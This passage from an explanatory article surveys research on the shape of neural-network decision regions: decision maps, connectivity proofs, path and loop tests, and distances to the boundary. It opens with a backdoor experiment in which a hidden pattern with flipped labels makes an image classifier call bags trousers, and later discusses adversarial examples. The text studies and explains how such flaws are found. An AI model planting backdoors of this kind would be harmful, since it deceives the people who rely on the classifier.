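They also trained a network on Fashion-MNIST data that they had corrupted by adding a small pattern to some images and changing their labels. The network was still 90% accurate on normal test images, so its accuracy gave little sign of the corruption. On the map, however, some trousers were unexpectedly close to bags. Images generated from that area showed bags with a pattern in the top right corner, and the network classified these bags as trousers.

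A similar search could reveal accidental labelling errors. In a toy example, Schulz and colleagues show a small island of one class around a single data point, a sign that the classifier has fitted that point too closely. The point might be mislabelled or just unusual, so someone would still have to check it.

Maps can also help compare classifiers if every map uses the same surface. DBM and SDBM choose the surface without using the classifier, so any difference in colour between two maps of the same data is a difference in predictions. In the iris tests, these maps correctly showed that logistic regression and neural networks had smoother boundaries than decision trees. DeepView's surface changes with the classifier, so two of its maps may differ because they show different inputs.

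A map is much less useful for showing that a problem is absent. Schulz and colleagues included 20 images with the hidden pattern among the 600 on their Fashion-MNIST map. Without those images, the surface might not have passed near the inputs that trigger the error, and the map could have looked normal.

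## Measurements in the full input space

Two patches of the same class on a slice may join outside it, and a decision map shows only one surface through the data. Checking whether a class forms a single connected region therefore requires working in all the input's dimensions. For some networks, there is a proof that every class is connected. For others, researchers search for paths between images of the same class that stay within the class, and measure the distance to the boundary in many directions.

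### Networks that cannot split a class

*Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions* proves that every decision region of a network is connected if the network meets three conditions, which Le and Phung (2019), in *When Can Neural Networks Learn Connected Decision Regions?*, restate:

- No hidden layer has more units than the layer before it, so none has more units than the input has features.
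- The weight matrix of every hidden layer has full rank. Given the first condition, this means that a layer's weighted sums can take any combination of values.
- The activation function, which each unit applies to its weighted sum, is continuous, always rises, and takes every value from minus infinity to plus infinity.

The third condition holds for the *leaky ReLU*, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant such as 0.1, but not for the ordinary ReLU, which replaces them with zero.

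The proof starts in the last hidden layer, where each class fills a convex region. In the XOR network, the straight line between two points of a class passed through features that no input produces. The three conditions rule this out by ensuring that every point in the last hidden layer's space is the output for some input. One can therefore map the line back through the network, one layer at a time. Undoing the activation function bends the line, but neither this nor undoing the weighted sums breaks it. If a layer has fewer units than the one before, many points share each output, but they differ only in directions the layer ignores, so straight lines join them. One can map a shrinking loop back in the same way, so each class's region in the input space is simply connected as well as connected.

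A wider layer makes separate pieces possible. Suppose a network has one input, x, and two leaky ReLUs, one receiving x and the other −x. With a constant of 0.1, their outputs add up to 0.9|x|. If the network predicts the positive class when this sum is above 0.9, that class has two pieces, x < −1 and x > 1. Le and Phung propose a broader test for networks of any width, under which a class's region is connected exactly when the scores that the network can produce for that class form a connected set. This network is a counterexample, because the sums above 0.9 form a single interval but the inputs that produce them form two separate ones.

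Even when the theorem applies, the pieces of a class may join only far from the data. If the XOR network uses leaky ReLUs, both units still depend only on s = x + y, so the weight matrix does not have full rank. The positive class has two pieces, one where s is between −0.59 and 1 and one where s is below −8. If the second unit depends on x + 1.01y instead, the matrix has full rank, so each class must be connected. The two positive pieces join, but only where y is below about −233, and the two negative pieces join only where y is above 50. The regions hardly change around the four data points, which are all within 1.5 of the origin.

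Most image networks are too wide for the theorem to apply. For example, a small CIFAR-100 network used in the loop tests below has 3,072 inputs and 65,536 units in its first layer. It also uses ordinary ReLUs.

Le and Phung extend the result to other common activation functions, including the sigmoid and tanh. These functions cannot output every value, so the extension requires the weights after the first layer to be non-negative. Each of these weight matrices must also contain a square block whose inverse is non-negative, so within that block each unit takes input from only one unit in the previous layer. For the sigmoid and tanh, a further condition forces all weights outside the block to be zero, which leaves each unit with a single input. No useful network has this structure, so the extension has little relevance to networks in practice.

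### Paths between images

If the theorem does not cover a network, researchers can look directly for paths that stay within a class. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built such paths for several image classifiers in *Empirical Study of the Topology and Geometry of Deep Networks* (2018). Swaminathan and Akgün report in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* that nearly straight paths were often enough.

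In *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024) looked for paths along which the network also stays confident. They measured the *loss*, −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives the class. A loss below 0.69 means that p is above one half, so the input is in the class's decision region. They aimed for a loss below 0.001, which means a probability above 99.9%.

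For two ImageNet pictures A and C of the same class, such as jackfruit, their method has three steps:

1. Compute the loss at 1,000 points on the straight line from A to C, and find the point B where it is highest.
2. Move B at right angles to the line to lower the loss, with a penalty for moving far. Call the result B′.
3. Join A to B′ and B′ to C with straight lines. If the loss is still too high on either half, repeat the steps there.

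In the jackfruit example, B and B′ look almost identical. The largest change to any pixel is between 1% and 5% of the brightest pixel's value.

Vrabel and colleagues also measured the loss on straight lines between 5,000 pairs of images of the same class. In the median pair, the highest loss on the line was 0.47 above the loss at the less certain end. At that highest point, the class's probability was about 63% of its value at the less certain end. They say they could always connect the examples they tried, but the 5,000-pair test covered only straight lines, so it doesn't measure how often the full method succeeds.

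They could also connect real images to adversarial ones. They altered a picture of a revolver until the network classified it as a golf ball, then found a path from it to a real picture of a golf ball. This took more than one round, because the first detour left high losses on both halves of the path. Across 5,000 such pairs, the median rise in loss along the straight line was 5.30, which divides the probability of the shared class by about 200.

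The shape of the loss along a line can therefore help detect adversarial images. On CIFAR-10, a detector based on it was 93.7% accurate against one strong attack, compared with 86.8% for the best of the other detectors. Against the simplest attack it reached only 69.8%, compared with 99.6%.

### Whether high dimension connects a class

Vrabel and colleagues conjecture that two inputs with similar outputs are almost always connected in a randomly initialised network if the input has enough dimensions. Their argument uses *percolation theory*, the study of when open cells in a grid form a continuous route.

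They divide the input space into cubes so small that the network's output hardly varies within each one. Two inputs are connected if a path of neighbouring cubes with about the same output joins their cubes. Suppose each cube independently has that output with probability 0.1. In a plane, a square has four neighbours, and the probability that none of them has that output is 0.9⁴, or 66%. In 3,072 dimensions, a cube has 6,144 neighbours. On average, about 614 of them have that output, and the probability that none does is less than 10⁻²⁸⁰.

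Real networks give similar outputs to neighbouring cubes, so the cubes are not independent. Vrabel and colleagues expect this to make connections more likely, but they have not proved it, so they call the claim a conjecture.

High dimension alone cannot ensure that a class forms a single piece. If s in the XOR network were the sum of 3,072 features instead of two, the negative class would still have two pieces, one on either side of the positive band. The conjecture depends on the randomness of the weights, and training removes some of that randomness. Vrabel and colleagues suggest that training favours functions that change little between similar inputs, but they say this needs more work.

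Their evidence from untrained networks is also thin. They show one pair of inputs, which they generated from noise for a ResNet18 with random weights and connected by a path of four straight segments.

### Filling loops

A connected region can still contain a loop that cannot shrink to a point. Swaminathan and Akgün test for this by trying to fill loops. They take four images that a network assigns to the same class and join them in a loop, using the path method of Fawzi and colleagues. They then try to stretch a surface across the loop without leaving the class. The first attempt blends the four images, x₁ to x₄:

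S(u, v) = (1 − u)(1 − v)x₁ + u(1 − v)x₂ + uvx₃ + (1 − u)vx₄,

where u and v go from 0 to 1. The middle of the surface, at u = v = ½, is the average of the four.

Next they classify a grid of points on the surface. If any point has the wrong class, they split the surface into four patches. If a new corner inside the loop has the wrong class, they move it slightly until the class is right. They repeat this for each patch, with up to 14 levels of splitting.

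They accept a patch if every grid point has the right class, or if its four corners have the right class and no two corners are further apart than a threshold. The threshold is roughly the distance produced by changing every pixel value by half a brightness level. If any patch still meets neither condition at the last level, the loop counts as unresolved.

| Networks | Loops tested | Loops filled |
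|---|---|---|
| Six trained on ImageNet | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Two trained on CIFAR-100 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Two untrained, with adjusted scores | 1,520 | 877 |

The ImageNet test used one loop for each of the 1,000 classes in each network. In 61 cases, the first run produced no result because an image was unusable or an output was missing, and Swaminathan and Akgün completed these later. No surface needed more than ten levels of splitting. The first blend was good enough for 6.5% of the loops in DenseNet-121, an older convolutional network, and for 41.5% in Swin-T, a more recent transformer.

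One untrained network assigned all 10,000 test images to the same class, so Swaminathan and Akgün adjusted the untrained networks by subtracting each class's average score. This spread the predictions over many classes but also changed the regions, so the comparison with trained networks doesn't isolate the effect of training. Some of the 643 unresolved loops may not surround real holes, since finer patches might have filled them.

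Although many of these loops remained unresolved, this doesn't contradict the conjecture about paths, because a connected region can have holes.

### A known hole, and what the test can miss

Filling every loop would not show that a region has no holes if the method could also fill loops around real holes. Swaminathan and Akgün tested whether it could, using an artificial region in 3,072 dimensions. The first two coordinates of each point in the region must lie in a flat ring, and the other 3,070 can have any value. A loop around the ring cannot shrink to a point without leaving the region.

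They varied the radius of the hole, measured in brightness levels:

| Radius of the hole | Result for the loop around it |
|---|---|
| 12, 4, 1 or 0.5 | Unresolved |
| 0.25, 0.1 or 0.05 | Filled, so the test missed the hole |

At the last level, 14,732 patches were still unfinished when the radius was 12. The software nevertheless reported success, so Swaminathan and Akgün counted unfinished patches separately. They found none in the trained networks.

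The method can miss small holes because it checks the smallest patches only at their corners. Swaminathan and Akgün checked a total of 8,450 points on two accepted surfaces for Swin-T and found six with the wrong class, all on the same surface and inside patches accepted for their small size. That surface therefore leaves the class in places, although a slightly different one might not. When they made the size threshold four times smaller, they filled 118 of 121 loops and failed to correct a corner in the other three.

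For CIFAR images with pixel values from 0 to 1, the default threshold corresponds to a distance of about 0.11. The measurements below show that many CIFAR images are closer than this to a decision boundary, so a patch small enough to meet the threshold can still cross into another class.

The measurements also cover only a sample of the possible loops. Each ImageNet loop passes through four images that the network assigns to the same class, and a class contains infinitely many other loops. The surfaces may include arrays with pixel values outside the normal range, which are not possible images.

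A proof that a class is simply connected would not rule out pockets of other classes inside it. A thick spherical shell, for example, is simply connected but hollow. To stop a loop from shrinking to a point in 3,072 dimensions, an obstacle has to extend in 3,070 of them, as it does in the artificial region. The small pocket of "car" that DeepView showed inside "ship" could therefore exist even if "ship" is simply connected.

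### How close the boundary is

Paiton and colleagues measured distances to the boundary around 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class. For each image, they first searched for the smallest change that alters the predicted class. They then searched for the smallest such change at right angles to the first, then at right angles to both, and so on, up to 50 directions. Each change had to keep the pixel values between 0 and 1. The search is approximate, so the boundary may be closer than measured, but not farther.

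They compared ordinary training with *adversarial training*, which includes images altered to fool the network. They report the results for ten directions as accuracies. For a ResNet-50, these correspond to the following shares of the 100 images whose class changes within a given distance:

| Distance | Ordinary, 1st direction | Ordinary, 10th direction | Adversarial, 1st direction | Adversarial, 10th direction |
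|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 12% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 89% | 12% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 28% | 4% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 60% | 19% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 81% |

A distance of 0.25 is equivalent to changing every pixel value by a little over one brightness level. In the ordinary network, the boundary was within that distance of 89 of the 100 images even in the tenth direction. The distance kept growing up to the fiftieth direction, but most of the increase came in the first few directions.

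This pattern means the boundary must bend around the image, or several boundaries with different classes must lie nearby. If there were only one flat boundary, a direction perpendicular to the shortest path to it would never reach it.

Paiton and colleagues also tried random combinations of the directions they had found, to see whether the boundary was much farther away between those directions. Usually it was not, though for some images it was. They conclude that adversarial examples fill large continuous areas close to ordinary images, rather than being isolated points as some earlier researchers had suggested.

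They measured how sharply the boundary bends at points near 50 of the images. It bent more in the directions they had found than in random ones, so random slices can make the boundary near an image look farther away and flatter than it is.

Adversarial training moved the boundary away from the images and made it flatter, but reduced accuracy on ordinary test images from 95.25% to 90.83%. In eight of the ten classes, crossing the boundary around an image led to a more even mix of other classes. A second, larger type of network showed similar changes in distance and curvature, but the mix became more even in only six classes. The training method affected the distances and curvature more than the type of network did.

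These results come from a small sample of 100 images, all of which both networks had classified correctly. Each CIFAR-10 network came from a single training run. The 50 directions are less than 2% of the 3,072 available. For the random combinations, Paiton and colleagues left out any direction in which the boundary lay beyond the valid pixel values. In some subspaces this excluded up to 60% of the directions for the ordinary network, so the average distance in those subspaces is probably larger than they report.

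### How one piece can look like many

A class's region can have a simple shape even if almost every point in it is close to the boundary. For example, a cube with sides of length 1 in 3,072 dimensions is convex, so it is connected and has no holes. Its centre is 0.5 from every wall, but a random point in the cube is only about 0.00016 from the nearest wall on average, because at least one of its 3,072 coordinates is almost certain to be very close to 0 or 1.

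A nearby boundary can also make it easier to connect two patches of a class. Where a slice shows a gap between them, the class may be only a short distance off the slice in some direction, so a small detour could join them. Vrabel and colleagues closed the gap in the jackfruit example by changing pixels by a few percent. On three surfaces that Swaminathan and Akgün examined in detail, correcting a corner never moved it by more than a tenth of their threshold, or about a twentieth of a brightness level per pixel value.

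This is probably why classes that look fragmented on slices turn out to be connected. Region counts on lines and planes include every gap, even when a small detour would go around it. They can still correlate with the generalisation gap because they measure how often the class changes along a line.

The connections may also depend on the same weakness as adversarial examples. Vrabel and colleagues point out that their search for B′ resembles the search for an adversarial example. The midpoint between two jackfruit pictures is a double exposure, and adding a barely visible pattern can be enough to make the network confident that it shows a jackfruit. Adversarial training moves the boundary farther from the training images, so detours might need larger changes or might not exist. Repeating the path and loop tests on adversarially trained networks would help show how much the connections depend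 on this weakness.

### What connectedness adds to a region label

Sapkota and Bhattarai's invertible design guarantees connected cells, whereas the tests on ordinary networks cover only selected images and loops. Still, all 6,000 loops tested in six ImageNet networks passed, and such networks are not considered easy to interpret. If ordinary networks also have connected classes, connectedness does not explain why one classifier would be easier to interpret than another.

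If each class in such a network is one connected region, the list of labelled regions has 1,000 entries and is the same as the list of classes the network was trained to recognise. A list is more informative when its regions divide a class further, as the two large bird regions in the CIFAR-10 classifier might, or when it includes the accuracy of each region.

Inputs in the same connected region also need not be similar. The altered revolver and the real golf ball were in the same connected region, although the label "golf ball" was wrong for the revolver.
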